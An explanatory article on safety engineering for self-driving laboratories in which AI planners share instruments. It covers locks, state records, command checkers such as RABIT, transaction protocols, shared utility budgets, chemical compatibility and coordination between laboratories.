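The 95% score for deciding where to send the robots was mostly due to a filter. In those trials, ordinary software drew safety perimeters around people and hazards and removed every position inside them before the model chose from the rest. Across both models and two styles of map, this worked in 36 of 40 fire trials. When the models received the full list of positions, they succeeded in only 11 of 40 and sometimes sent robots close to the fire. For accidents involving people, one model succeeded in 19 of 20 trials with the filtered list, but the other succeeded in only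 8. Both models are small and no longer new, so a current one might read the map better, but Munguia-Galeano and colleagues conclude that the system is not ready for full-scale use as a safety system.

The better vision-language model is also slow, taking 6.7 seconds to answer the most accurate set of questions about an accident. A mobile robot moving at 0.4 m/s would travel 2.7 m in that time. The robot should therefore stop as soon as its own scanner detects someone, and the model can then suggest where to park. Before the robot moves again, ordinary software should check that the suggested position exists, is clear of people and exits, and can be reached by a safe route.

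## Checking each command against the current state of the laboratory

A check that a parking spot is clear holds only for the moment at which the software makes it. If somebody steps onto the spot a second later, the robot still has permission to drive there. The same gap between check and action exists at every instrument. Suppose planner A wants to put a vial of flammable solvent in the reactor block, which is empty and cold:

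1. At 10:00:00 planner A reads the block's temperature as 25 °C and sends the arm to fetch the vial.
2. At 10:00:02 planner B sets the block to 150 °C for its own samples.
3. At 10:00:10 the arm lowers the solvent into the block.

If the block warms by 12 °C a minute and the solvent boils at 65 °C, the block reaches that temperature 3 minutes and 20 seconds after planner B's command. Flammable vapour then escapes, or pressure builds under the cap.

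When planner A repeats its check just before the arm lowers the vial, it has to read the block's target temperature, which is already 150 °C, as well as its current temperature. After eight seconds of heating, the block is only at 26.6 °C, so with the current temperature alone planner A would see almost no change and go ahead. Even with both readings, planner B's command could arrive in the second or two that the arm takes to let go.

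A lock closes the gap if planner A takes it before reading the temperature and keeps it until the vial leaves the block. If planner A reads first and then queues for the lock, planner B could take the lock, set the block to 150 °C and release the lock. Planner A would then get the lock while the block is heating, with only an outdated reading of 25 °C. The lock must also cover the whole block, not just a single position.

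Instead of holding the lock while the arm fetches the vial, Planner A can attach a condition to its command. The coordinator gives the block's settings a version number and raises it with every change. The command is then "lower the vial only if the settings are still at version 41". Planner B's change raises the version to 42, so the command fails. The coordinator has to compare the numbers and lock the block in one uninterrupted step. Otherwise, the settings could still change in the short time between the comparison and the lock.

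The drivers can enforce conditions too. The heater's driver could sensibly refuse any target above the lowest temperature limit of the vials inside, but the block was empty at 10:00:02, so planner B's command would have passed. The arm's driver therefore also needs a rule against lowering a vial into a block whose target exceeds that vial's limit. With both rules, whichever command comes later fails. A hardware cut-out at 50 °C would protect the solvent even if the software were faulty, but somebody would have to reset it before any campaign could run at 80 °C.

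### Keeping the record true

All of these safeguards except the cut-out rely on the coordinator's record of targets, vials and limits. That record will be wrong if the coordinator marks an action as done when it has only sent the command. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes that a device return one of three answers. "Accepted" means that the command has entered the device's queue, "completed" means that the device has met a stated condition, such as a stable temperature, and "failed" means that it cannot finish. A coordinator that treats "accepted" as "completed" can send the arm towards a lid that has not opened yet.

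People also change commands. During the OpenAI model's campaign at Ginkgo Bioworks, the model's instructions included a negative volume of water. According to Scientific American, technicians noticed the problem and ran the experiments at a slightly larger total volume. A simple range check would catch a negative volume. The record must also include the volume that went into the well, because otherwise the model learns from results paired with the wrong mixture.

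Every reading needs to carry the time the instrument took it. Suppose the centrifuge's clock is five seconds ahead. Its lid opens at 14:00:00, but the centrifuge stamps the event 14:00:05. The arm reaches in at 14:00:03, so a record sorted by these times shows it going through a closed lid. An error in the other direction could hide a real collision. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* proposes storing the device's own time, the time on a central clock that only runs forwards, and the measured offset between the clocks. It warns that the order in which messages arrive does not establish which event came first, but the team's software so far stores only the arrival time.

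A correct timestamp lets the coordinator reject readings that are too old. A reasonable limit is:

maximum age = change that the laboratory can tolerate ÷ fastest possible rate of change

If a block warms by 12 °C a minute and the tolerance is 2 °C, a temperature reading stays recent enough for 10 seconds. A lid can open at any moment, so no reading of its position is recent enough unless a lock or latch holds it in place. Missing values, outdated values and estimates that software has used to fill gaps should all carry a flag.

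Samples need an identity that does not depend on where they are supposed to be. A code printed on each vial provides one, as long as a scanner reads it. When the arm moves vial A-17 from position 3 of the block to the centrifuge, a scanner reads the code as the vial comes out, and the coordinator changes the vial's location to "gripper". The coordinator changes it to "centrifuge, place 2" only when a camera shows the vial there and the gripper empty. If either check fails, the coordinator records the location as "unknown" instead of entering an unconfirmed one, and keeps both places unavailable until somebody finds the vial.

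A sample's custody is the sequence of its holders. At each handover, the giver and the receiver should both confirm the sample's code, even when the receiver is a chemist taking a vial away by hand. That handover is the most likely to fail, because she can forget to scan the code. *Safe-SDL* points out that biological laboratories already have to document custody and storage conditions for regulators, so the same log can be used for tracking samples and for meeting that requirement.

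A code identifies the vial but not its contents. If a dispenser runs dry, a vial with the correct code holds the wrong mixture. *Safe-SDL* recommends that independent kinds of measurement agree before a critical step. The remedy for the by-product with the same mass as the intended compound was to add nuclear magnetic resonance, which distinguishes molecules by structure.

### The shared state dictionary at Janelia

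Virginie Ruetten at the Janelia Research Campus keeps the state of her microscope rig in one shared record. The rig uses a two-photon microscope, which images living tissue with a laser. Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview* explains that it used to depend on seven vendor programs with no common interface. *Model Hardware Standard*, a review of the early trials by the software company noze, adds that she had to start them in a fixed order. She replaced this arrangement with one dictionary, a table of names and values, in memory that every program on the computer can share. Any process that attaches to it can read the state of the whole rig. Ruetten says adding a camera now takes minutes instead of several days.

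The idea came from Arco Bast, a postdoctoral scientist at Janelia, and according to the blog elmerdata.ai, the Model Hardware Standard grew out of it. The trial is good evidence that a shared record makes integration easier, but much weaker evidence about safety between competing users, because a rig that runs one experiment serves a single set of goals. noze describes who can read the dictionary, but neither noze nor Anthropic's announcement explains who may write to it.

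Writing is where a shared dictionary can go wrong. Suppose the invented laboratory kept the block's occupied positions in one entry, which currently lists 1 and 2:

1. The arm's program reads "1, 2" because it has just put a vial in position 3.
2. A chemist's program reads "1, 2" because she has just taken out the vial in position 2.
3. The arm's program writes "1, 2, 3".
4. The chemist's program writes "1".

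The entry now shows position 3 as free, although a vial is there. Both programs changed the list correctly, but the later write erased the earlier one. Programmers call this a race condition. The documentation of Dataguzzler-Python, software for controlling laboratory instruments, warns that parallel operations can disappear or seem to happen in the wrong order unless something synchronizes them. Python protects a single assignment within one program, but not a sequence of reading, changing and writing, or separate programs that share memory.

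Other instrument software handles the problem in various ways. MagScope, a microscope program, keeps images and motor readings in shared memory and uses locks to coordinate access. PyCCAPT, which controls an atom probe, includes a key that shows which processes own the shared variables. One symbol in the key means "ownership not yet audited", a useful label that most laboratories would need if they listed their own variables. In ZP lab's *rpc scope*, a single server drives the microscope, while users' programs send it commands and subscribe to changes in its state.

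The server model works best for two AI planners. Drivers report readings, planners send requests, and only the coordinator changes the record. This is somewhat slower, which matters for a microscope that streams images but hardly at all for a block that takes minutes to heat. The record should also keep the target temperature and the measured temperature in separate entries. If a single entry called "temperature" held both, planner B's target of 150 °C and the sensor's reading of 25 °C would keep overwriting each other.

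### RABIT at the Hein Lab

RABIT checks commands against such a record in a working laboratory. Wattoo and colleagues built it in 2024 with the Hein Lab, a chemistry laboratory at the University of British Columbia where students write short Python scripts to control a robot arm, a centrifuge, a hotplate and other devices. Some of those scripts had already caused damage. For example, the glass door on the solid dispenser broke because a programmer forgot the command to open it before the arm went in.

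The team developed its rules by searching three months of recorded commands for regularities, asking the laboratory's researchers what worried them, and collecting the checks already in their scripts. Where the recordings conflicted with what the researchers said, the team used the researchers' rule. It ended up with eleven general rules and four specific to the Hein Lab. One general rule keeps the arm out of a device whose door is closed, and another keeps the door from closing while the arm is inside. One of the Hein Lab rules allows a vial into the centrifuge only if it has a stopper.

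To apply the rules, RABIT describes each action by what must be true before it and what should be true after it. It then handles every command in the same way:

1. It intercepts the command before the device receives it.
2. It compares the command's conditions with the recorded state and stops the experiment if one is unmet.
3. For an arm movement, it checks the whole path in a simulator, or only the destination if no simulator is available.
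4. It works out what state the devices should be in afterwards, then lets the command through.
5. It reads the devices' actual state and raises an alert if this differs from the expected one.

Trying unsafe commands on real equipment is risky, so the team tested in three stages. The first used a simulator of the arm, with the other devices added as plain boxes. The second used a testbed with two inexpensive arms and devices made from cardboard or toys. The third took place in the Hein Lab itself. The testbed exposed faults that the simulator could not represent, such as a vial in the gripper hitting the bench when the arm alone would have cleared it.

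In the hardest test, a collaborator played a careless programmer and made 16 dangerous changes to the testbed's scripts. RABIT caught 8 at first, 12 after the team modified it, and 13, or 81%, when the simulator was also running. The 12 caught without the simulator included all six changes that could have broken expensive equipment, but only one of the three that would have wasted chemicals. RABIT raised no false alarms, which matters because people learn to ignore a tool that keeps interrupting them. Wattoo and colleagues warn against reading 81% as a detection rate for real laboratories, because they had not tested the tool exhaustively or used it in several laboratories.

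RABIT failed to detect that a script had left out the command to pick up a vial. The experiment continued without the vial because the gripper had no sensor to show that it was empty. RABIT also failed to detect a problem when the collaborator sent one of the arms to an impossible height and the arm skipped the movement without reporting an error. A skipped movement can be dangerous if it was meant to steer the arm around an obstacle.

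RABIT also let the two arms collide. Each arm measured positions from its own base, and when the team converted both to a common map, the positions were wrong by 3 cm on average, which is more than the width of many vials. Better cameras or more precise arms might have made the common map usable. The team instead kept the arms apart by letting only one move at a time, with the other folded in a known position, or by dividing the bench with a virtual wall.

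The checks added about 0.03 seconds to a command without the simulator and about 2 seconds with it, which more than doubled the time per command. Most of the 2 seconds came from the simulator's graphical display, which the team planned to bypass. Setting up the tool took more effort. A Hein Lab researcher needed about three hours to describe the devices, and the team spent four more finding mistakes in the description, such as a minus sign in a coordinate. Such mistakes can make a dangerous movement look safe.

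RABIT would need two changes before it could protect planner A's solvent. The first is to check commands against more current information. RABIT reads the devices after each command and uses that state to judge the next one. If planner A's script waits an hour between commands, the stored state is an hour old, and RABIT would miss any change another program made in the meantime. Reading the devices again before each check would shorten this gap, and sending both planners' commands through one copy of RABIT, with locks, would close it. The second change is to add a rule that compares a vial's contents with the temperature of the block. None of the original fifteen rules does this, so RABIT would not have stopped the arm even if it had known the exact state of the laboratory.

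When RABIT appeared, Wattoo and colleagues knew of no earlier work on the safety of self-driving laboratories to compare it with. Later projects have kept the basic sequence of checking, acting and comparing. noze reports that in a Carnegie Mellon trial of the Model Hardware Standard, the system blocked all six induced faults before any device moved. *Safe-SDL*, from February 2026, proposes going further by predicting the physical consequences of a command as well as checking its conditions.

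### A transaction that cannot be undone

*Safe-SDL* bases its protocol on database transactions, which group related changes so that if a failure occurs partway through, none of them are kept. The protocol is called CRUTD, after its first five steps: create, read, undergo, test and do. Suppose the example laboratory buys a syringe pump, and planner A wants to add 4 ml of a reagent to a vial in the block, in a reaction that gives off heat.

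1. **Create.** Planner A submits the request, and the software logs it together with the planner's reasoning.
2. **Read.** The coordinator locks the pump, the block and the vial, then records the current sensor readings.
3. **Undergo.** A simulated copy of the laboratory carries out the addition, including the temperatures along the way.
4. **Test.** Software compares the prediction with the laboratory's limits and allows for uncertainty in the model.
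5. **Do.** The pump starts. If the readings depart too far from the prediction, the software aborts.
6. **Confirm.** Sensors verify the result, and the coordinator releases the locks.

Locking before reading is the right order, as planner A's solvent illustrates, but it keeps the block locked while the simulation runs. This is harmless if the calculation takes less than a second. If a detailed calculation takes an hour, the coordinator could simulate without a lock, then lock the devices and repeat the calculation only if their state has changed.

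The comparison with databases holds for some properties of a transaction better than for others.

| Property | In a database | In the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Atomicity | All the changes take effect or none does. | The pump can fail with half the reagent in the vial. |
| Consistency | Every finished change obeys the rules. | Software can check only what it measures or models. |
| Isolation | Simultaneous changes do not disturb one another. | Locks keep other agents away, but the vial goes on reacting. |
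| Durability | A finished change survives a crash. | The log survives, while the sample may evaporate or decay. |

The serious problem is atomicity, the requirement that a transaction either finish or have no effect. A database can restore its earlier state after a failure, but if the pump jams after adding 2 ml, nobody can take the reagent back out of the mixture. *Safe-SDL* calls for "appropriate rollback" after a failure but doesn't explain what that means for a liquid. Here rollback can only mean a further action that leaves the vial safe. The block might keep cooling the vial until the 2 ml has reacted, or a pump might add something that stops the reaction. Each of these actions needs its own check, since adding cold solvent to a hot mixture can make it boil over.

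Retrying is worse than doing nothing, because a planner that receives "failed" and repeats the request would bring the total to 6 ml, 50% more than the recipe allows. *Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* includes a unique number on each request, which lets the software recognize a repeat but not determine how much reagent went in. For that, the laboratory needs a balance under the vial or a reliable reading of the syringe's position. The vial and the pump should also stay locked after an abort until somebody has accounted for the missing 2 ml.

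*Making Self-Driving Laboratories Auditable* shares a corresponding author with *Safe-SDL* and discusses these limits more openly. It requires each driver to mark steps with irreversible physical effects, so that the coordinator can apply stricter approval rules to them or forbid automatic retries. When several devices must act together, none of them starts until every device that supports a readiness check has confirmed that it is ready. This prevents the pump from starting while the stirrer is offline, but it cannot prevent the stirrer from failing a minute later.

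The paper therefore continues the checks during the action and any waiting time afterwards. Its monitor calculates three margins and uses the smallest:

- (temperature limit − temperature) ÷ temperature scale
- (force limit − contact force) ÷ force scale
- (clearance around the glassware − minimum clearance) ÷ distance scale

The scales make margins in degrees, newtons and millimetres comparable. For planner A's solvent, suppose the limit is 50 °C, the temperature scale is 10 °C, and the software intervenes when the margin falls below 0.5. It would act as the block passes 45 °C, 100 seconds after planner B's command and 100 seconds before the block reaches the solvent's boiling point. That may be early enough, depending on how much the block's temperature keeps rising after the heater is off. The software responds to outdated or missing readings the same way it responds to a small margin.

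Neither design has much evidence behind it yet. *Safe-SDL* describes itself as version 1.0 and leaves deployment results to future versions. The later paper describes a working control program, but its safety tests on hardware are still to come.

### What a simulated copy can predict

Robot movements are the easiest to simulate because the shapes and distances can be measured in advance. RABIT's simulator traced the arm's actual path through the laboratory, so it caught the skipped movement that the ordinary rules had missed. But it modeled equipment crudely, as boxes. A Hein Lab researcher pointed out that a centrifuge is shaped more like a hemisphere, so a box either blocks safe movements around the lid or leaves part of the machine outside.

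Heat is harder but often manageable. Suppose the vial in the pump example ends up with 10 g of liquid, which needs 20 J to warm by 1 °C, and the complete reaction releases 1,200 J. If planner A added all the reagent at once and it reacted immediately, the temperature would rise by:

1,200 J ÷ 20 J per °C = 60 °C

Starting at 25 °C, the mixture would reach 85 °C. Spread over 30 minutes, the same reaction releases heat at an average of 0.67 watts. If the vial loses 0.05 watts for every degree above its surroundings, the mixture levels off about 13 °C above them and stays below 40 °C. The same reasoning explains why the planner in *Safe-SDL*'s example had to switch to dropwise addition.

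This prediction depends on inputs such as the heat the reaction releases. Earlier measurements may provide that value for a well-studied reaction, but it may be a guess for a new one, and self-driving laboratories exist largely to try new reactions. *Safe-SDL* suggests using conservative assumptions and tighter limits until experiments provide better values. For example, the coordinator could simulate the addition with twice the expected heat and approve it only if the result is still safe.

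Some failures are missing from the simulation's model altogether. When Genentech tested the Model Hardware Standard on a protein measurement, the liquid foamed. Anthropic reports that researchers had to explain to Claude that the resulting errors were physical and not software bugs. noze adds that Claude had first retried in the same well, which made more bubbles. A simulation that didn't model foam would have approved those retries. It would also miss a worn seal, a mislabelled bottle or a vial that the record places in the wrong position, because it starts from the same record as every other check.

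A simulated copy of a shared laboratory also has to include changes that other agents have already started. It would approve planner A's solvent if it had only the block's current temperature of 25 °C, but adding planner B's target of 150 °C would let it predict the boiling three minutes ahead. It cannot predict what planner B will request next, so the locks are still necessary.

*Safe-SDL* would keep comparing predictions with measurements after the step has started, and restrict the work if they diverge. It should check for readings that are too low as well as too high. Ten minutes into the slow addition, the model predicts that the vial will be at about 35 °C. If the sensor shows 26 °C, every temperature limit is satisfied, but the reagent may be collecting in the vial without reacting. The pump should stop at that point, because the collected reagent could still react and release its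 heat all at once.

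## Limiting hazards that arise from combined actions

Even if a simulated copy approves planner A's step and then planner B's, running both at once can make the laboratory unsafe. Suppose both campaigns boil off solvent to concentrate their products. The extraction system, which draws vapour out of the room, can move 1,000 m³ of air an hour, and each campaign needs 600 m³. Each driver accepts its own campaign's request because 600 is less than 1,000, but together the campaigns need 1,200 m³. If the airflow divides evenly, each campaign gets only 500 m³ and some of its vapour drifts into the room.

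Every instrument in this case is within its limits. Lowering each campaign's limit to 50% of capacity would protect the room when two campaigns run at once, but not three, and would leave half the capacity idle whenever one ran alone.

*Safe-SDL* offers a way to write down the missing rule. It describes the whole laboratory as one list of values, including equipment temperatures, stocks of materials and conditions in the room. The laboratory is safe only while every constraint on those values holds at the same time. Each constraint is a formula whose result must not exceed zero, so the one for extraction would be:

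airflow for campaign A + airflow for campaign B − capacity ≤ 0

*Safe-SDL* gives examples of constraints, including limits on temperature and pressure, chemical compatibility, zones closed to robots, and the order of steps. A laboratory would have to add constraints for its own shared utilities, and its staff may not know all of them. In *Multi-Agent AI Could Coordinate Future Autonomous Materials Labs*, Gaulin reports a warning from two NIST researchers that individually safe settings could be hazardous in combination. They consider this risk especially hard to assess in exploratory research.

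### Reserving a share before the work starts

The coordinator can enforce such a constraint as a shared budget, a total from which every campaign must reserve its share before it starts:

shares already reserved + new request ≤ capacity − safety margin

With a margin of 10%, the extraction budget is 900 m³ an hour. Planner A reserves 600, so the coordinator refuses planner B's request for another 600. Planner B can wait, or use the remaining 300 to boil off its solvent at half the rate. Planner B needs the answer before heating starts, because hot solvent keeps evaporating after the heater switches off. The coordinator has to check the total and record the reservation in one uninterrupted step, as with the version number on the block's settings.

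Budgets differ in when a share becomes free again.

| Budget | What a campaign reserves | When the share is free again |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The highest airflow it will need | The vapour has stopped |
| Cooling | The most heat it will give off at once | The equipment no longer needs cooling |
| Electrical load | The power it needs at each stage | The machine has stopped drawing that power |
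| Stored solvent | The largest volume it will keep | The solvent has left the room, including as waste |
| Waste | All the waste it will produce | Somebody has replaced the full bottle |

Exceeding the budget for cooling can upset the budget for ventilation. Suppose both campaigns condense their solvent vapour with water from a chiller that can remove 1,000 W, and each condenser gives off 600 W. If the chiller's loop holds 10 kg of water, which takes about 42,000 J to warm by 1 °C, the extra 200 W warms it by about 17 °C in an hour. The condensers then catch less vapour, so the extraction system has to remove more than the planners allowed for. A cautious coordinator would reserve enough airflow for a failed condenser, and an interlock could switch off the heaters when the water gets too warm.

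Whether machines overload a shared circuit can depend on when each one draws its peak power. The reactor block draws 1,200 W while it warms up and 300 W to hold its temperature. The centrifuge draws 900 W as it speeds up, and the mobile robot's charger draws 800 W. Together these peaks reach 2,900 W, which would overload a 2,300 W circuit. But the block takes less than five minutes to reach 80 °C, and if the centrifuge starts after that, the total stays at or below 2,000 W. This assumes that the heater can run at partial power. A heater that holds its temperature by switching fully on and off still draws 1,200 W whenever it is on. A circuit breaker would protect the wiring from an overload, but it would also cut power to everything else on the circuit, perhaps including a stirrer that keeps a reaction safe.

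Solvent and waste accumulate, so their budgets need different bookkeeping. If the room may hold at most 10 litres of flammable solvent and planner A has already ordered 6, the coordinator should refuse planner B's order for another 6. Using the solvent does not free any of planner A's share, because the liquid moves into a waste bottle, where it is just as flammable. The waste bottle also has its own budget. If it already contains 2.5 litres, has a fill limit of 4 litres, and each campaign will add 0.9 litres, the coordinator can approve one campaign but not both, which would bring the total to 4.3 litres. Waste still takes up space in the bottle after a planner's lease expires, even though the expiry may free equipment such as the centrifuge.

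People use these budgets without reserving anything, as when a chemist opens a fume hood and takes some of the extraction capacity. If the airflow meter reads 750 m³ while planner A has reserved 600, somebody is using the other 150, and the coordinator should treat only 150 of its 900 m³ budget as available.

Reserving for the worst case leaves capacity idle most of the time. A laboratory might accept a little overbooking of electricity, because a breaker cuts the power if a circuit is overloaded, but not of extraction for a toxic vapour. *Scalable Multi-Agent Lab Framework for Lab Optimization* (Kusne and McDannald, 2022) describes software that simulates a whole facility, with several agents running campaigns under limits such as equipment use. A laboratory could add limits on extraction and waste to such a simulation to estimate in advance how long each safety margin would make campaigns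 wait.

### Materials that should not meet

A waste bottle with plenty of room for a liquid can still be unsafe because of what it already contains. Suppose campaign A discards nitric acid that it used to dissolve the metal from its used catalyst, and campaign B discards ethanol. Both wastes are routine, but when mixed they can heat up and give off gas, which may burst a closed bottle.

To prevent this, the coordinator can sort materials into groups, such as oxidizing acids and flammable solvents, and keep a table of which pairs of groups are allowed to mix. For twelve groups, the table covers 66 pairs. The coordinator has to check each new liquid against everything already in the bottle, not just the last addition. The table is only an approximation, because some mixtures react only when a third material is present, or only above a certain concentration or temperature. When the table has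 no entry for a pair, the safe choice is to put the new liquid in a separate bottle.

The table should also cover less obvious places where chemicals can mix. A shared dispensing tube keeps a little of the last liquid. The contents of closed bottles on one shelf can mix if the bottles leak, so incompatible chemicals need separate trays. Vapours from ammonia and hydrochloric acid can meet in the extraction duct and form a solid that can settle there.

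These checks all depend on labels. If campaign A's waste label lists "metal salts in water" and omits the acid, the coordinator will detect no hazard in adding ethanol. A label must therefore include cleaning agents, leftover starting materials and by-products as well as the main ingredients. That is difficult in a self-driving laboratory, which may make compounds that have no safety data. The record should distinguish "tested, none found" from "nobody has checked", because a blank field could mean either. The coordinator should treat a container with an incomplete label as incompatible with everything until a person has dealt with it.

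Materials that are safe together can still ruin a result. If campaign A's catalyst stays in a shared tube, it may break down campaign B's product, and planner B would blame the solvent. Rinsing reduces the residue by a predictable amount if the liquids mix well:

fraction left = (volume left in the tube ÷ (volume left in the tube + rinse volume))^number of rinses

With 0.1 ml left in the tube and 1 ml per rinse, each rinse leaves about 9% of the catalyst. Three rinses leave 0.075%, which is less than a microgram if there was 1 mg to begin with. Material that sticks to the walls washes out more slowly. Whether a microgram matters depends on the next campaign. Planner A has no information about which campaign that will be, so the coordinator has to choose the cleaning procedure. On the LC-MS, the coordinator can insert a blank run, with no sample, and check for campaign A's peak.

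The calculation does not work for living contamination. Rinsing away 99.9% of the bacteria in a tube may achieve little if the rest multiply overnight, so the tube needs sterilizing.

### LAP's three levels of safety

The Lab Agent Protocol (LAP), the proposed standard with leases and numbered grants, separates the hazards that an instrument can detect from those that only a coordinator can. Zhu and colleagues divide safety into three levels:

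1. Device safety means staying within an instrument's physical limits. The software for that instrument must reject a temperature that is too high or a command given while an interlock is open.
2. Authorization safety means getting a person's consent for an action that is hazardous, costly or hard to reverse.
3. Workflow safety concerns steps that are acceptable one at a time but unsafe in combination. It also covers runaway spending and measurements from an instrument whose calibration has expired.

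Boiling off solvent could pass the first two levels in both campaigns. The heaters are within their limits, and the laboratory may have classed the step as routine. LAP bases the safety class on what one instrument does, so a second rig across the room cannot change it. Only the coordinator has access to the whole workflow in LAP, so Zhu and colleagues make it responsible for the third level.

One tool for this level is a warning that travels with a sample. If an instrument has made a compound that reacts with air, it records this in a block of data called "sampleCondition". Before the next instrument loads the sample, both that instrument and the coordinator must compare the warning with the instrument's limits. This would stop a robot from taking an air-sensitive powder to an instrument that measures samples in open air. The warning is a partial exception to the rule that only a coordinator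 can catch such hazards, because the receiving instrument can act on it alone but cannot add up the extraction that all the other instruments are using.

LAP requires a warning only for facts available to the instrument that produced the sample, so a reactor that cannot detect peroxides will not report them. As with waste labels, the absence of a warning is weak evidence that a sample is safe.

LAP's cost cap is also a budget, but it applies to each lease separately. Two planners with caps of $500 each can spend $1,000 between them even if the laboratory has only $800, and a planner that gets a new lease also gets a new cap. Cost is also a poor measure of danger, since a cheap step may release a lot of vapour. Zhu and colleagues expect the coordinator to enforce cumulative limits on cost or exposure, which could include extraction, but they leave the method to each laboratory.

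LAP also makes the coordinator easy to bypass. It requires a coordinator for workflows with hazards across instruments, but always allows another route to each instrument. An agent that contacts the heater directly gets only the first two of the three levels of protection. A laboratory with shared budgets should prevent this by having its instruments accept only reservations issued by the coordinator.

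### When the coordinator fails

If every reservation goes through one coordinator, its failure affects the whole laboratory. If it crashes while campaign A is boiling off solvent, the extraction system must keep running to remove the vapour, and new work should wait. An independent sensor that cuts power to the heaters if airflow drops too low would protect the room even if no software were working.

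A backup coordinator helps, as long as the two coordinators never grant the same capacity. If a network fault separates them just after the main coordinator gives planner A 600 m³, the backup has not received that reservation and could give planner B another 600 m³. One remedy is to keep the record on three computers and count a reservation only when at least two have stored it. Any two of the three include at least one that stored planner A's reservation, so planner B's request would fail.

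Fixed quotas are simpler. If campaigns A and B are always limited to 450 m³ each, they stay within the 900 m³ budget without communicating. But the laboratory cannot safely switch to quotas when the coordinator fails, because campaign A might still be using the 600 m³ it had reserved. If campaign B then used its 450 m³, the total would be 1,050 m³, more than the system can move.

A coordinator with a wrong capacity figure or a faulty compatibility table is harder to detect than one that has crashed, because it keeps approving work. Its calculations should at least be simple enough to check, and adding up airflow does not require a language model. According to Gaulin, the NIST researchers suggest using language models to communicate with people, and more interpretable, physics-based systems to control equipment within set bounds.

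### Samples and errors that cross between laboratories

More laboratories may soon share campaigns. In *A Grassroots Network and Community Roadmap for Interconnected Autonomous Science Laboratories*, Ferreira da Silva, Abolhasani and colleagues (2025) proposed a network that laboratories would build from the bottom up, because the United States had no national programme to connect them. A successor paper, *Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Science* (2026), finds that this gap has been partly filled. The government's Genesis Mission now links national laboratories' computers, data and robots, and its 26 official challenges include AI-driven autonomous laboratories.

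A storage reading from another laboratory can be out of date by the time a shipment arrives. Suppose planner A sends 1.5 litres of solvent to a partner laboratory whose system shows room for 2 litres. If a local campaign stores another litre while the parcel is in transit, only 1 litre of room is left. To prevent this, planner A needs a reservation that the partner's coordinator holds until the parcel arrives. The reservation could tie up storage for days, so it needs an expiry date and a plan for late parcels.

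Samples can also change in transit. A temperature logger in the box can show whether the courier followed a label that reads "keep at 4 °C". Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that LAP can record a handover but cannot ensure that the right sample arrived, because someone may mislabel it in transit or load the wrong one. The receiving laboratory should scan the code, check the logger, and run its own compatibility check, since its waste and storage differ from the sender's.

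Errors can spread faster through shared results than through parcels. For example, if one site's temperature sensor reads 10 °C too high, the site may report that a mixture is stable at 100 °C when the vials only reached 90 °C. A second site with an accurate sensor could then heat the mixture to 100 °C and cause it to decompose. If four other sites have already copied the first result into their databases, a planner could mistake the five records for separate confirmations.

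LAP would make it easier to trace such an error. Each result must include its units, its uncertainty, the calibration behind it and a signature. The signature would show which site produced the number, but a faulty sensor's readings can carry a valid signature. A second site should therefore repeat any measurement behind a safety limit, using different equipment, before anyone else relies on it. The dispute over the A-Lab's new materials suggests that people should also help review the result.

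### A central hub or direct connections

Linked laboratories can send their requests through a central hub or connect to one another directly. The Science Context Protocol (SCP) uses a hub. *SCP* (Jiang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) describes a hub that keeps a register of tools and instruments, turns a researcher's goal into several possible plans, and estimates the time, cost and risk of each. After somebody chooses a plan, the hub sends the steps to servers at each site, which control the local instruments, enforce local access rules and report the instruments' condition. If a result looks wrong, the hub can pause or abort the remaining steps and, where it is safe, reverse earlier ones.

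The hub is well placed to detect conflicts between experiments, and SCP includes software to do this and to forecast demand. The software warns when plans overload instruments, data or computing budgets, but Jiang and colleagues do not list ventilation or waste among the resources it checks. A site's server can also register with more than one hub, and each hub would then have information only about its own experiments. Two hubs could repeat the extraction problem if each approved an experiment that needs 60% of the extraction capacity.

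A platform with more than 1,600 tools uses SCP, but many of these tools are databases and computer models, so the total is a poor measure of SCP's use with physical equipment. The case studies include preparing laboratory protocols, screening 50 molecules by computer and engineering fluorescent proteins. None involves two campaigns competing for the same utilities.

LAP connects laboratories directly. A shared directory helps a planner find an instrument but never passes on commands. The planner requests a short-lived permission from the laboratory that owns the instrument, then contacts the instrument directly. Zhu and colleagues criticize SCP's hub as a single point of trust and possible failure. The objection is fair, but they are proposing a rival design, and LAP has no implementation to compare with SCP's hub. If LAP's directory fails, planners cannot find new instruments, but work already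 under way can continue. The drawback is that nobody has an overview of all the laboratories. The owner's coordinator should therefore reserve extraction, storage and waste capacity before it issues the permission, because later commands may not pass through it.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's INTERSECT lies between these designs. *INTERSECT Architecture Specification* (Kuchar, Boehm and colleagues, 2023) describes independent systems that exchange messages through a shared broker, while each facility keeps its own administrators and operators. A campaign can include a formal request for approval. The specification lists "emergent behavior" from interactions between systems as a feature of the architecture. This may benefit research, but a combined hazard is also behaviour that no single system shows alone. The specification leaves out policies on cybersecurity and data sharing, so facilities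 have to agree on those separately.

Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *The INTERSECT Federated Architecture for the Scientific Laboratory of the Future* reports that a team released version 1.0 of INTERSECT and applied it to the institution's own self-driving laboratories. Facilities under one institution can share safety rules and managers, but five organizations in different countries might not.

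The best-known campaign of that wider kind searched for organic laser materials. Zhu and colleagues describe a single AI-managed campaign across laboratories in Toronto, Vancouver, Glasgow, Illinois and Fukuoka. Working asynchronously, the sites made and tested more than 1,000 candidates and identified 21 top performers. The campaign used an existing control system, ChemOS 2.0, but still needed custom work to connect the sites, and Zhu and colleagues argue that this work would not carry over to a new partner. The result is good evidence that distant laboratories can pursue one goal productively, but it does not show how well the sites would have handled a mislabelled sample or an outdated safety limit.

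For physical hazards, who makes the final decision matters more than whether laboratories connect through a hub or directly. A hub in another city may be the best place to divide a campaign between sites, but its data on a room's airflow will always be older than the local data. Each laboratory's coordinator should therefore be able to refuse any outside request, and the local interlocks should work when the connection is down.

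### Harmful projects divided into harmless-looking requests

Local refusal is much weaker protection against deliberate misuse. A person with a harmful biological project could divide it into requests that each look harmless and send them to different laboratories. Each laboratory might correctly approve its part given the information it has. As with air extraction, limiting each request does not limit the combined effect. That effect is much harder to assess here than total airflow, which can be calculated by addition, because the purpose of a project has to be inferred and many legitimate projects include the same ordinary steps.

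The safety checks described so far were not designed to catch hazards that arise from combined actions. AutoDNA, for example, tests its instrument code in a simulation to catch execution errors. Turner quotes James Zou's commentary on the system, which says that "Operational safety is not the same as biosecurity." An experiment that nobody should perform can still run without a fault. Haibo Chen, one of AutoDNA's developers, says that the laboratory would need a dedicated biosafety and biosecurity plan, with explicit human authorization and a way to monitor and pause experiments.

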